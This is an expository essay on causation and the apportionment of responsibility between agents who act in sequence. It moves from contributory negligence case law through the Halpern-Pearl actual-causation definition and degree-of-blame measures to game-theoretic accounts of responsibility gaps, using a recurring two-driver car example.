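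Australian judges have described the comparison differently. In *Pennington v Norris* (1956), a driver going at about 30 mph on a misty night, with a partly fogged windscreen, hit a man who had walked into the road without looking. The trial judge divided responsibility equally, but the High Court of Australia reduced the pedestrian's share to 20 per cent after comparing how far each man had fallen short of reasonable care. The order of events has no obvious place in this comparison. The court left open whether the last opportunity rule had survived the new apportionment statute.

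Other decisions that Lord Reed discussed suggest that the final moments can still affect a claimant's share.

| Case | What happened just before the harm | Claimant's final share |
|---|---|---|
| *McCluskey v Wallace* | A driver failed to notice a ten-year-old who was crossing carelessly | 20% |
| *Eagle v Chambers* | A driver impaired by alcohol failed to see a woman walking down the middle of a well-lit road | 40% |
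| *Ehrari v Curry* | A pedestrian stepped directly in front of a car travelling at a reasonable speed, and the driver reacted too slowly | 70% |
| *Stapley v Gypsum Mines* | A miner worked under a dangerous roof that he and a colleague had failed to bring down | 80% |

Lord Reed said that the pedestrian in *Ehrari* could be called the "more direct and immediate cause" of the damage, because the pedestrian had interrupted an otherwise safe situation. In *Stapley*, both miners were at fault for giving up on the roof, but only the man who died was at fault for then working beneath it. The House of Lords raised his share from 50 to 80 per cent. But he had also knowingly disobeyed an order to stay out, and the driver in *Ehrari* had not been going too fast. The claimants with the largest shares therefore both made the decisive final move and compared worst with the other side in blame.

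### What counts of judgments can show

Finding out how judges usually divide responsibility requires more than a few leading cases. Goudkamp and Nolan (2016), in *Contributory Negligence in the Twenty-First Century*, collected 368 trial-level decisions from England and Wales between 2000 and 2014. Their summary for the University of Oxford Faculty of Law reports that the plea of contributory negligence succeeded in 60 per cent of the claims, and that when it did, judges reduced damages by an average of 40.5 per cent. The most common reductions were simple fractions such as one-half, which fits Lord Reed's description of apportionment as "rough and ready".

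We can learn little from these figures about the weight courts give to acting last. Goudkamp and Nolan examined whether results varied with the claimant's age and gender, the type of damage, the setting and the year, but they did not examine the order in which the parties acted. An average reduction of 40.5 per cent is consistent with a large penalty for last actors or with none at all. The courts in these decisions also compared claimants with defendants, not one wrongdoer with another. Goudkamp and Nolan's later book covers more decisions, 572 at trial level and 129 at appellate level, according to the Law Gazette's review of it.

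To measure the effect of acting last, researchers would have to record who had the last real opportunity to avoid the harm in each case and compare cases with similar degrees of fault. They would still depend on the judges' accounts of the facts, and a judge who thinks a pedestrian was mainly responsible may well emphasise how suddenly she stepped into the road.

### Is legal causation a fact or a moral conclusion?

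In cases involving intervening acts, too, judges may decide who ought to pay and then describe that person as the cause. Legal realists, a group of American lawyers prominent in the 1920s and 1930s, took this view. One of them, Leon Green, argued that judges could use talk of causation to explain decisions they had already made on other grounds. William Prosser and W. Page Keeton later wrote in their textbook on torts that "responsible cause" would be a better name for proximate cause.

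*Henningsen v. Markowitz* (1928) gives the realists some support. A New York shopkeeper illegally sold an air rifle to a 13-year-old boy. The boy's mother tried to return it, and when the shopkeeper refused to take it back, she hid it. Six months later the boy found the rifle and took turns with a friend shooting at a paper target. One shot blinded a seven-year-old in one eye. The court held the shopkeeper liable, reasoning that the "active force" of his wrongdoing had not yet come to rest. That test seems unworkable, though a court would understandably want the shopkeeper to pay.

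Formalists such as Moore hold that proximate causation is an objective fact. In their view, causing harm makes a person more blameworthy, so a court must establish the cause before it can assign responsibility. They regard it as a mistake when moral fault affects the causal finding.

Joshua Knobe and Scott Shapiro reject both positions. They argue that people first judge whether an act broke a norm, then use that judgement to select a cause, and then use the causal judgement to decide who is liable. People therefore make moral judgements twice, but their reasoning is not circular, because judging that an act was wrong is different from judging that someone is liable for its results.

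Some of the evidence comes from experiments. In one story, a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, leaving her without one when she needs to write down an important message. Only the assistants are allowed to take pens. Participants tend to say that the professor caused the problem and the assistant did not, although both acts were equally necessary.

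Another experiment used a harmless outcome to rule out a reply a realist could make, that participants simply want to blame the professor. A man acquires the right-hand bookend of a pair and his wife buys the left-hand one, so the couple own the set. Participants saw the wife as less of a cause of this when her husband stole his bookend than when he bought it. Nobody deserves blame for owning a matching pair, so a wish to excuse her cannot easily explain the difference.

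The effect of breaking a norm also depends on how the causes combine. In a third experiment, a motion detector goes off if at least one person enters a room, and two people enter at the same time. Participants rate one of them as less of a cause when he had been told to stay away. Knobe and Shapiro argue that a simple desire to blame wrongdoers would not produce this result.

They then tested their theory on the cases in Prosser and Keeton's textbook, which they chose because its authors were realists. They found that when both acts are needed for the harm, a later act usually breaks the causal chain if it is a worse wrong than the earlier one. For example, a driver who injures someone remains liable for the later harm if a doctor treats the patient with ordinary carelessness, but not if a nurse knowingly gives the patient a possibly lethal dose of morphine. Similarly, someone who digs a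 dangerous hole in a pavement remains liable if one passer-by carelessly knocks another into it, but not if the push is deliberate. If this is right, later actors relieve earlier ones of liability because of how badly they behaved, not because they acted last.

The theory fits many of the cases, but partly because it is flexible. Courts have disagreed about whether someone who sells a dangerous object to a child is still liable if the child's parents fail to hide it. Knobe and Shapiro explain this by saying that sometimes the parents' conduct was worse and sometimes the seller's, but they have no independent measure of which was worse. They also need a special rule for protective duties, as in *Hines*, and they concede that no experiment has tested it. Their theory also treats rare events as abnormal in much the same way as wrongful ones, yet a person who carelessly leaves an oil tank uncleaned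 is still liable when lightning ignites it.

Their objection to the realists is stronger. Some American states do not allow close relatives to sue one another for negligence. In one of those states, a drunk driver who runs over his wife may owe her nothing, but no judge would deny that he caused her injuries. Realists can answer that judges invoke causation only when they have no simpler reason for a decision. But then it is unclear why the court in *Henningsen* did not just ask how far the shopkeeper's duty extended.

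British and Australian judges have often appealed to common sense instead. According to Legal Helpdesk Lawyers' note on *March v Stramare* (1991), the High Court of Australia treated causation in a case of successive careless acts as a question of fact, to be decided by common sense and experience. The court did not regard the but-for test as definitive, though later statutes revived that test.

The UK Supreme Court went further in *Hughes* (2013). Hughes was driving safely but without insurance when a car on the wrong side of the road hit him head-on, killing its driver. Prosecutors charged him with causing death by driving while uninsured, an offence that does not require proof of fault. The court quashed his conviction. It reasoned that, as a matter of common sense, a driver causes a death only if something in the way he controlled the car involved "some element of fault" and contributed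 more than minimally to the death.

The result seems fair, but it builds fault into the meaning of causation, as a realist would expect. Simester thinks this was a mistake. He argues that some causation is simply physical and does not depend on anyone's fault, as when a bullet stops a heart or a stab wound goes on bleeding. If causation were only a legal conclusion, saying that someone is liable because he caused the harm would add nothing. Simester accepts, however, that moral considerations help determine when a person causes harm through someone else's intervention. He also separates the size of a person's causal contribution from what the law should do about it.

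On his account, John was part of the physical sequence that led to the pedestrian's death, whereas Hank only failed to interrupt it. But John's fault was staying in his lane, which was also a failure, in his case to divert a car already heading towards the pedestrian. The physical difference between John and Hank may therefore not match any difference in fault.

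## Counterfactual definitions of actual causation

Judges who find the but-for test inadequate often fall back on common sense. Philosophers and computer scientists have instead tried to repair the test by working out which facts to hold fixed when imagining that an event had not happened. The most influential repair is a definition that the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published in 2001 and revised in 2005. Halpern revised it again in 2015. The definition does not break the tie between John and Hank, but a related measure of blame can if the two men knew different things.

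### Structural causal models

The definition applies to a structural causal model, which consists of variables and equations that give the value each variable would take if someone changed the others. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, gives the example of a forest fire. Let L be 1 if lightning strikes, A be 1 if an arsonist drops a lit match, and F be 1 if the forest burns; each is 0 otherwise. If either the lightning or the match is enough to start a fire, F = max(L, A), the larger of the two values. If the wood is so wet that it takes both, F = min(L, A), the smaller.

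The equations run in one direction. Setting L and A determines F, but setting fire to the forest in some other way does not make lightning strike. To find out what would have happened without the match, a modeller replaces the equation for A with A = 0, leaves the other equations alone and recalculates F. This change is called an intervention, and it gives a definite answer as long as the equations contain no loops.

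Exogenous variables get their values from factors outside the model. They cover whatever the modeller takes for granted, such as the weather or the arsonist's motives, and their values together make up the context. The other variables, including L, A and F, are endogenous, and only these can be causes or effects. If no endogenous variable represents oxygen, oxygen cannot be a cause of the fire in that model. A modeller studying fires on Mount Everest, where oxygen is scarce, might well include it.

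Halpern argues that defining causation with equations that already describe causal relationships is not circular, because the equations describe only what interventions would do. Two people can agree that either lightning or a match would burn the forest and still need a definition to decide which event caused a particular fire.

### The definition, condition by condition

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, states the latest version in three conditions. Write M for the model, u for the context, X = x for the possible cause and φ for the outcome. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ if the following are all true:

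- **AC1:** (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ
- **AC2:** There is a set of other variables W, with actual values w, and an alternative value x′ such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ
- **AC3:** No smaller part of X = x satisfies AC1 and AC2.

The symbol ⊨ means that the statement on its right is true in the model and context on its left. The arrow ← marks an intervention, ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".

AC1 requires that the possible cause and the outcome both actually happened. AC2 extends the but-for test. It requires that the outcome would disappear if the possible cause were changed, but allows other variables to be held at their actual values. AC3 excludes irrelevant details. Without it, if dropping a match caused a fire, then dropping a match and sneezing would also count as a cause.

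If the modeller holds nothing fixed, AC2 is the ordinary but-for test. Any single event that passes that test is therefore an actual cause, and Halpern proved that the same holds for the 2001 and 2005 versions. The definition also identifies causes that the but-for test misses.

In *Causality Without Causal Models*, Halpern and Pass (2025) use the example of a loan to defend holding facts fixed, which can look like a trick for getting the desired answer. An applicant's gender might affect the decision in two ways, through salary and through the lender's prejudice about who repays. Finding the effect through salary alone requires varying the applicant's gender while holding fixed the lender's opinion of the applicant's reliability. Halpern and Pass sum up the general idea by saying that A is a cause of B if it is a but-for cause given some other fact that is actually true.

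### Two stones and one bottle

The usual example of pre-emption involves Suzy and Billy, who both throw stones at a bottle. Suzy's stone gets there first and shatters it. Billy's aim is just as good, so his stone would have shattered the bottle if hers had not. Suzy's throw fails the but-for test, although most people would call it the cause.

Halpern's model has five variables: whether each person throws, whether each stone hits the intact bottle, and whether the bottle shatters. Suzy's stone hits if she throws it. Billy's stone hits if he throws it and Suzy's has not already hit. The bottle shatters if either stone hits.

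| Change | Fact held fixed | Suzy's stone | Billy's stone | Bottle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Hits | Does not hit | Shatters |
| Suzy does not throw | None | Does not hit | Hits | Shatters |
| Suzy does not throw | Billy's stone does not hit | Does not hit | Does not hit | Stays intact |
| Billy does not throw | Any actual fact | Hits | Does not hit | Shatters |

Billy's stone did not actually hit the bottle, so a modeller may hold that fact fixed. The bottle then survives if Suzy does not throw, which makes her throw a cause. The same argument does not work for Billy, because it would require holding fixed that Suzy's stone missed, when it actually hit. Recent works, including *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026), still use this solution. Unlike the courts' method for the two fires, this solution does not depend on the damage happening slightly later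 without the first event.

In a case of overdetermination, lightning strikes and the arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have burned the forest. Removing the lightning makes no difference because the match still falls, and this remains true whichever actual facts a modeller holds fixed. The forest survives only if both are absent, so the modified definition counts the lightning and the match together as the cause, and each as only "part of a cause".

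In the two earlier versions, the lightning and the dropped match were each a cause by itself, because a modeller could test the lightning while imagining that nobody had dropped a match. Those versions needed a further condition to stop Billy's throw from also qualifying as a cause. Halpern accepts that some people will prefer the older answer. He thinks that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes in the new version. A court that adopted the new version would have to treat being part of a cause as enough for liability. Otherwise, the two people whose fires joined would both escape liability.

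The stricter rule removes some strange results. Suppose candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2. Under the earlier versions, B's two supporters are not causes of A's victory, but they become causes if the ballot also lists candidate C, for whom nobody votes. This is because those versions allow a modeller to suppose that eight of A's voters had switched to C. A would then have led C by 9 to 8, and one supporter of B could have produced a tie by switching to C. The modified definition does not allow that supposition, so B's supporters are not causes.

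### Comparison with the NESS test

The NESS test is the older answer to overdetermination. Under this test, the lightning and the match are each a full cause, because each is a necessary element of its own sufficient set.

Pre-emption is harder for the test to handle. In an example that Halpern discusses in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison can work. The poisoning and the drinking seem sufficient for Pamela's death, and the poisoning is necessary to that set, so Claire appears to have caused the death. Richard Wright, the legal scholar who developed the test, replied that the poison could be a cause only if Pamela was alive when it took effect. Halpern objects that adding this condition does not make the set any more sufficient, because if Pamela drinks the tea she will die either from the poison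 or from something that kills her sooner. He thinks the test needs a definition of "sufficient".

*The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) gives a counterfactual definition of actual causation. It counts a set of events as sufficient for an outcome if, given those events, the outcome's own equation produces it whatever values the other variables take. Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a stone at a bottle, and only Suzy's stone hits and shatters it. The equation for the bottle shattering depends only on whether a stone hits it, so Suzy's hit was sufficient. A hit by Billy would also have been sufficient, but it never happened, so his throw was not a cause.

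Wright distrusted formal accounts such as Pearl's, but Beckers argues that a structural equation is very close to what Wright called a causal law. Beckers's definition combines the NESS test with a weak requirement that a cause must make a difference. Halpern's *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) had already given a NESS-style definition that agrees with the Halpern-Pearl definition in all the examples he and Pearl had considered.

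### Ranking possibilities by how normal they are

Some pairs of cases have the same equations, but people judge them differently. Suppose an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee. A bodyguard, who does not know this, adds an antidote, and the victim survives. Either the absence of poison or the antidote was enough for survival, just as either the lightning or the match was enough for the fire. Under the earlier versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition, the antidote was therefore a cause of the victim's survival, although most people would say it did nothing.

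Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock dealt with this by ranking possible situations by how normal they are. When applying AC2, a modeller may use only situations that are at least as normal as what actually happened. The antidote counts as a cause only if the modeller imagines that the assassin poisoned the coffee. Poisoning coffee is both rare and wrong, so the ranking can exclude this situation.

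A ranking also helps with failures to act. Suppose a hospital patient stays ill because his doctor forgot to treat him. The other 99 doctors did not treat him either, and treatment by any of them would have cured him. But doctors normally treat their own patients and leave other doctors' patients alone. With a ranking that reflects this, only the patient's own doctor is a cause. The common law reaches a similar result by requiring a legal duty to act.

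Halpern thinks rankings can also represent the law of intervening acts, since a modeller can treat a malicious later act as abnormal. But he admits that rankings give modellers a lot of freedom, since they can remove an unwanted cause by ranking the necessary possibilities low enough. He answers that psychology and law limit what people can reasonably call normal. Frequency, moral rules and accepted conventions all count towards what is normal, but they can conflict.

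### John and Hank in the model

A simple model of the two-driver car needs a variable for the lane John chooses and one for Hank's response. Hank can leave the car alone, steer it left or steer it right. If Hank steers, the car ends up in the lane he chooses. Otherwise, it stays in the lane John chose. The pedestrian dies if the car ends up in his lane.

| Case | What the drivers did | If John had chosen the other lane | If Hank had acted correctly | Actual causes |
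|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed intervention | John stayed in the man's lane and Hank left the car alone | The man lives | The man lives | John's failure and Hank's failure |
| Bad intervention | John kept to an empty lane and Hank steered into the man's lane | The man dies | The man lives | Hank's override |

In the missed intervention, both failures pass the but-for test, so both are actual causes. As with that test, their order makes no difference.

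Order mattered in the case of the two stones only because Suzy's hit stopped Billy's stone from reaching an intact bottle. Neither John's failure nor Hank's stopped the other from having its effect. Adding variables for the time of each event would not help. Halpern reports that when he and Pearl did this for the two stones, nothing essential changed.

In the bad intervention, John's choice makes no difference once Hank has steered into the other lane, and holding actual facts fixed does not change this. John's choice is not part of a larger cause either, because Hank's override satisfies AC2 by itself and AC3 therefore rules out any larger set that includes it.

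Hank could have steered left or right instead of leaving the car alone, so it helps to specify which alternative we are comparing. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a version of the definition in which one event rather than another causes one outcome rather than another. In the missed intervention, Hank's leaving the car alone rather than steering left caused the man to die rather than live. Leaving it alone rather than steering right made no difference, since the car was already in the right-hand lane.

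A normality ranking could distinguish between the drivers, but the result would depend on whether "normal" means what people should do or what they usually do. Hank was supposed to correct John's mistakes, so by the first standard, a situation in which he does so is more normal than what happened, and his failure remains a cause. But if secondary drivers hardly ever use the override, a modeller who went by frequency could exclude that situation and leave John as the only cause. This would be a poor reason for excusing Hank, because he would still have a duty to correct mistakes even if most secondary drivers neglected it.

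### Degree of responsibility

All of these definitions give yes-or-no answers. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a measure of degrees of responsibility. An agent's degree of responsibility is 0 if the agent is not a cause of the outcome and 1/(k+1) otherwise, where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change to make the agent pivotal.

Suppose Mr B wins an election by 11 votes to 0. No single voter could have changed the result. But for any given voter, if five of the others had voted for Mr B's opponent, the result would have been 6–5 and that voter would have been pivotal. So k is 5, and each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6.

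| Result | Changes needed to make a majority voter pivotal | Each majority voter's degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| 6–5 | 0 | 1 |
| 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 |
| 1001–0 | 500 | 1/501 |

The sum of these degrees varies from case to case. It is 6 for the six winning voters in a 6–5 election, but less than 2 for the eleven in an 11–0 election. A court would have to rescale the degrees before using them to divide damages.

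John and Hank were both pivotal, so each has a degree of 1. If two people's fires join and either fire alone would have burned the house down, each person has a degree of only 1/2. Chockler and Halpern recognise that this conflicts with the usual rule in American tort law that each wrongdoer is fully liable. Under that rule, if two stones hit a $100 bottle at once and one of the throwers has no money, the owner may be able to recover the full $100 from the other.

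The measure is also poor at identifying a main contributor. Chockler and Halpern imagine that one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch and another dumps 100 pounds. The porch can bear only 999 pounds, so it collapses. They say that each person has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, and suggest weighting the variables so that the first person's degree is higher. But the porch would have held if either load had been absent, so under their own definition both people were pivotal and each has a degree of 1.

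Weights do not change this. In their weighted formula, an agent's degree is the agent's weight divided by the sum of that weight and the weight of everything else that must change. When nothing else must change, the result is 1 whatever the agent's weight, so the formula always produces a tie between people whose acts were all necessary, as John's and Hank's were. Weights would matter if the porch could bear only 99 pounds, so that either load would have broken it. Weighting by pounds would then give 0.9 and 0.1.

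Other versions of the measure have been easier to suggest than to justify. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern mentions halving responsibility with each extra change, or counting how many changes would make an agent pivotal. Suppose one voter controls a block of eight votes and can split it, another controls three, and both back Mr B. The first voter is pivotal. The second becomes pivotal if the first splits the block 4–4, so the second voter's degree of responsibility is 1/2. It would still be 1/2 if the second voter had one vote and the first had a thousand. In the eight-vote case, the counting method gives 3/8 instead, because only three of the eight possible changes to the first voter's block make the second pivotal. Psychologists have since tested such measures against people's judgements.

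Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure. It assigns the same degree to the only voter in a 1–0 election as to each of the 100 voters who back the winner in a 100–99 election, although those 100 may feel that they share the responsibility.

### Degree of blame

A person can be fully responsible in this sense and still not deserve blame. A child who pokes at the trigger of a gun out of curiosity and kills his father has a degree of responsibility of 1, but he may have had no idea that the gun could hurt anyone. Chockler and Halpern therefore define degree of blame as the agent's expected degree of responsibility, given what the agent believed before acting:

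Degree of blame = Σ (probability of a situation × degree of responsibility in that situation)

The sum covers every situation that the agent thought possible. For example, suppose ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, who dies. Only one rifle has a live bullet, and none of them knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. But each marksman thought there was a one in ten chance that he had the live bullet, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

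The formula does not specify which beliefs to use. If a doctor gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies, the degree of blame is 0 given the doctor's own beliefs. A lawyer could argue that the doctor should have known of the danger and checked the patient's blood pressure. The degree of blame is much higher given the beliefs the doctor should have had. Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories have relied on what the agent believed beforehand, what the agent should have believed, and what the agent believed afterwards.

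The order of events can affect blame because people who act later often know more. Suppose John sees the pedestrian but stays in his lane because he is 90 per cent sure (an invented figure) that Hank will override him.

| What John thinks Hank may do | Probability | Outcome | John's degree of responsibility for a death | Contribution to John's blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override him | 0.9 | The man lives | 0 | 0 |
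| Leave the car alone | 0.1 | The man dies | 1 | 0.1 |

John's degree of blame is 0.1. Hank can see that John has not changed lanes and knows that the man will die unless Hank acts, but he leaves the car alone, so his degree of blame is 1.

This illustration assumes that Hank notices the danger, has time to act and knows that the override works. If he was looking out of the side window and was 95 per cent sure that John would steer away, his degree of blame would be 0.05, though he should have been watching the road. The illustration also assumes that John's confidence is reasonable. If John should have known that secondary drivers miss half of all such mistakes, his degree of blame would rise to 0.5. If the calculation used what the men believed after the accident, when both knew that Hank had not intervened, both degrees of blame would be 1.

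Hank's higher figure therefore comes from what he knew, and acting last matters only because it gave him that knowledge. American courts made a similar distinction when they applied the last clear chance doctrine to inattentive claimants, who recovered damages only if the defendant knew of their situation.

The calculation also assigns John less blame the more he relies on Hank, although relying on someone else to save a pedestrian seems like a fault in itself, much like leaving a truck on a highway because other drivers will probably steer round it. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that their definitions leave out intentions and the alternatives open to the agent, and that moral judgements need both.

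### The choice of variables

Every result so far depends on how the modeller describes the situation. Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* (2005) accepts that the choice of model is ultimately subjective. A model of the two stones that includes only the throws and the shattering treats Suzy and Billy alike. The definition gives the expected answer only if the model also includes variables representing which stone hits.

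The two-driver car has the same problem. Suppose the second variable records only whether Hank presses a button that moves the car into the other lane. In the bad intervention, John's correct choice is then a but-for cause of the death, because if he had driven towards the pedestrian, Hank's button would have moved the car to safety. In the earlier model, where Hank chose a particular lane, John was not a cause.

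Halpern sees this dependence as an advantage because it focuses the argument on how the world works. Whether the override selects a lane or just switches lanes is a factual question that anyone could answer by examining the car. He compares this to a shooting in which two people fired. A lawyer who wants to prove that one of them killed the victim will offer evidence such as the side on which the bullet entered. That evidence plays the same role as the variable that represents which stone hit the bottle.

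The facts don't settle every choice of variable, though. When a drunk 18-year-old dies in a road accident, a road engineer may look at the sharp bend, a politician at the legal drinking age and a psychologist at the driver's recent break-up. Halpern lets each use a different model, since each wants to prevent a different kind of mistake. This is reasonable for people looking for lessons, but a court has to reach one verdict. Hank's lawyer could treat Hank's inaction as part of the background, leaving John as the only driver who caused the death, and John's lawyer could do the reverse.

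Researchers have made some progress on choosing causal models but have no complete method. In *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014), Halpern showed that adding suitable variables resolves many supposed counterexamples, but he also stressed how much the verdicts depend on the model. Halpern and Hitchcock concluded in *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) that far more work was necessary before anyone could use causal models in applications.

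### Disputed verdicts

Critics have also produced many cases in which one of the definitions seems to give the wrong answer. In an example Halpern discusses, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. Whether each company counts as a cause depends on how much pollutant is enough to kill the fish.

| Amount that kills the fish | Verdict under the modified definition |
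|---|---|
| 120 kg | A and B are both causes |
| 80 kg | Only A is a cause |
| 50 kg | A and B together are the cause, and each is part of it |

The middle row is controversial. Company B's 60 kilograms made no difference, because A's pollution was enough by itself, but Halpern notes that the law would typically treat B as a contributing cause. Under the earlier definitions, whether B is a cause depends on whether A could have dumped an intermediate amount, such as 50 kilograms, which seems a strange basis for B's liability. Halpern suggests using degree of blame instead. If B did not know how much A was dumping, B may deserve some blame even though it was not a cause.

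In another case, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's coffee, and the assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. The victim survives. Under all three versions of the definition, the antidote caused the victim to survive, because without it the poison would have been fatal. This seems wrong, since there would have been no poison without the antidote. Halpern's solution is a normality ranking that excludes the possibility that the assassin adds poison when there is no antidote.

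In *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) objects to this way of testing definitions because people's intuitions about the examples are often subjective. He starts from the purpose of claims about actual causes, which he takes to be helping people communicate and learn how a causal system works. Someone unsure whether a model is correct has reason to consider simpler models too. In the case of the two stones, he removes the link from Billy's stone to the bottle, so the model no longer determines what happens to the bottle if Suzy's stone does not hit it. In this simpler model, the bottle might have survived without Suzy's throw, so the throw is a cause.

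Beckers gives a principled reason for ignoring Billy's stone. But his new definition gives almost the same results as his previous one, so it is more likely to change researchers' justifications than their answers.

Researchers have not settled on one definition. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) describes a cycle of proposals and counterexamples, and says some philosophers now argue for several concepts of actual causation instead of one. The modified Halpern-Pearl definition is still used, for example in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026). Halpern wrote in 2015 that he knew of no convincing way to argue that any definition was the right one, and that one could at best show that a definition was useful.

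The choice of definition matters less for John and Hank than these disputes suggest. Beckers pointed out in 2020 that definitions in the Halpern-Pearl family all treat but-for dependence as sufficient for causation. His own definition and his formalisation of the NESS test do too. Both drivers are causes under all of these definitions, unless someone adds a normality ranking that excludes one of them.

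A different objection, from Liu and Belle (2025) in *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus*, is that structural models lack a way of reasoning about time and do not distinguish actions from their effects. Liu and Belle instead use an ordered history of actions. Suppose a robot picks up a fragile object, drops it, and then picks up a second object. To find out what broke the first object, they remove actions from the start of the history, delete any later action that has become impossible, and check whether it still breaks. Removing the first pick-up, for instance, makes the drop impossible. Under their definition, the cause is the first pick-up and the drop together.

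Order matters in this account because earlier actions make later ones possible. But the account gives no special status to the last actor. It is also awkward to apply to John and Hank, since the history contains only actions and both men failed to act. A modeller would first have to represent staying in the lane and leaving the override alone as actions, or describe what each man planned to do in response to the other, as game theorists do.

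## Formal accounts of agents who move in turn

Game theorists use trees to represent people who act one after another. Each branching point, or node, belongs to the person whose turn it is. Each branch is something that person can do, and each end point is an outcome. A tree shows who could still have prevented a harm at each moment, so a definition of responsibility can depend on that.

Shi and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility in Multi-Step Decision Schemes*, study finite trees in which everyone knows the whole tree and sees every earlier move. Their trees contain no probabilities.

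### Counterfactual responsibility

An agent is counterfactually responsible for an outcome if, at some point on the path that people actually took, the agent had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. A strategy is a plan for what the agent will do at each of their own nodes. The definition develops the principle, discussed by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. Mohsen and Naumov (2026) point out in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* that Frankfurt constructed cases in which the principle fails.

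Backward induction finds the points at which an agent had such a strategy. It starts from the outcomes and works back to the beginning. To find where Hank could have guaranteed that the pedestrian would live:

1. Mark every outcome in which the man lives.
2. Mark any node of Hank's from which at least one branch leads to a marked point.
3. Mark any node of another person's from which every branch leads to a marked point.

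Once repeating steps 2 and 3 marks no more nodes, Hank is responsible for the death if the actual path passed through a marked node. Suppose, as before, that Hank can steer left, steer right or leave the car alone. He can steer left if John stays in the man's lane, and leave the car alone if John changes lanes. Both of Hank's nodes are therefore marked, and Hank is responsible.

John, by contrast, never had a strategy that was certain to save the man. With the roles reversed, a node of Hank's is marked only if all its branches are safe, and none of his nodes qualifies, because he can always put the car in the man's lane. Only Hank is therefore counterfactually responsible, which breaks the tie between the two drivers.

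But John escapes responsibility only because Hank could have steered a correctly driven car into a pedestrian. If the override could only move the car away from pedestrians, John could have guaranteed the man's survival by changing lanes, and both men would be responsible. It is odd for John's responsibility to depend on whether Hank could have done something nobody expected him to do.

The requirement that a person could have guaranteed a better outcome tends to excuse those who act early, because more people can still spoil the outcome after them. In one of Shi and Naumov's examples, any worker on an assembly line can ruin the product beyond repair. If the last worker ruins it, that worker is counterfactually responsible for the damage. If the first worker ruins it, nobody is, because the later workers might have ruined it anyway. The first worker is responsible only for the narrower fact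 that he or she damaged it.

Acting last is still not enough to make someone responsible. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) describes an accident in which Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow light and a lorry behind him, too heavy to stop in time, hit his car. The collision broke his neck, though he recovered.

| | Lorry driver brakes | Lorry driver continues |
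|---|---|---|
| Uncle brakes | Collision | Collision |
| Uncle continues | No collision | No collision |

Once the uncle had braked, both of the lorry driver's options led to a collision. The uncle could have guaranteed no collision by driving on, so he alone is counterfactually responsible. This result depends on where the tree begins. A tree that began a minute earlier could include the lorry driver's decision about how closely to follow, and he might then be responsible too. The Privy Council faced a similar choice of starting point over the defective brake in *Loach*.

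Someone who acts early can be solely responsible for a decision that others make. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, imagine a dean who can settle a question or pass it to a committee of three, who vote by paper ballot. Only the dean is responsible for whatever the committee decides, because the dean could have guaranteed either result and no committee member could.

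### Outcomes for which nobody is responsible

Naumov and Tao also analyse the rule for launching American Minuteman II nuclear missiles. The President must first order a launch, and two officers must then turn their keys at the same moment. The keys are 12 feet apart, so neither officer can turn both.

| What happens | Who is counterfactually responsible |
|---|---|
| The President gives the order and both officers turn their keys, so the missiles launch | The President and both officers |
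| The President gives no order, so there is no launch | Nobody |
| The President gives the order but at least one officer does not turn the key, so there is no launch | Nobody |

Suppose an enemy has attacked and the President fails to order a retaliatory strike. The President is not responsible for the failure to launch, because either officer might have refused to turn the key, so the order would not have guaranteed a launch. If the President gives the order and one officer refuses, that officer is not responsible either, because the other might also have refused. This holds even if the other officer did turn the key, although the refusal would then be a but-for cause of the failure to launch.

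A responsibility gap is an outcome for which no individual is responsible. Naumov and Tao proved that a yes-or-no procedure has no gaps exactly when every path passes through a point at which one person can secure either answer. They call such a procedure an elected dictatorship. The theorem assumes that everyone knows what has happened so far, and it fails if there is a third possible answer.

Diffusion is the opposite of a gap: two or more people are responsible for the same outcome. The order of moves can affect both. In an example from Jiang and Naumov, Ann, Bob and Charles enter a salsa competition that requires a woman and a man in costumes of the same colour. Each has a red, a white and a blue costume.

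| How they choose | Who is responsible if no colours match |
|---|---|
| Independently | Nobody |
| Ann, then Bob, then Charles | Bob and Charles |
| Bob, then Charles, then Ann | Ann |

Each man can match Ann if she has already chosen, and Ann can match either man if she chooses last. Having people choose in turn cannot remove diffusion that exists when they choose independently, because anyone who could guarantee a good outcome without seeing the others' choices can still do so after seeing them.

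Jiang and Naumov treat diffusion of responsibility as a defect, since people who share it can blame one another or wait for someone else to act. Mohsen and Naumov take nearly the opposite view and look for procedures that make at least a set number of agents responsible for every harm, so that each can guard against the others' mistakes.

### Removing the last possibility

Another definition, achievement seeing-to-it, comes closer to the last-opportunity principle. It assigns responsibility to whoever removes the last possibility of a different outcome. Unless the outcome was unavoidable from the start, there is exactly one such person on each path.

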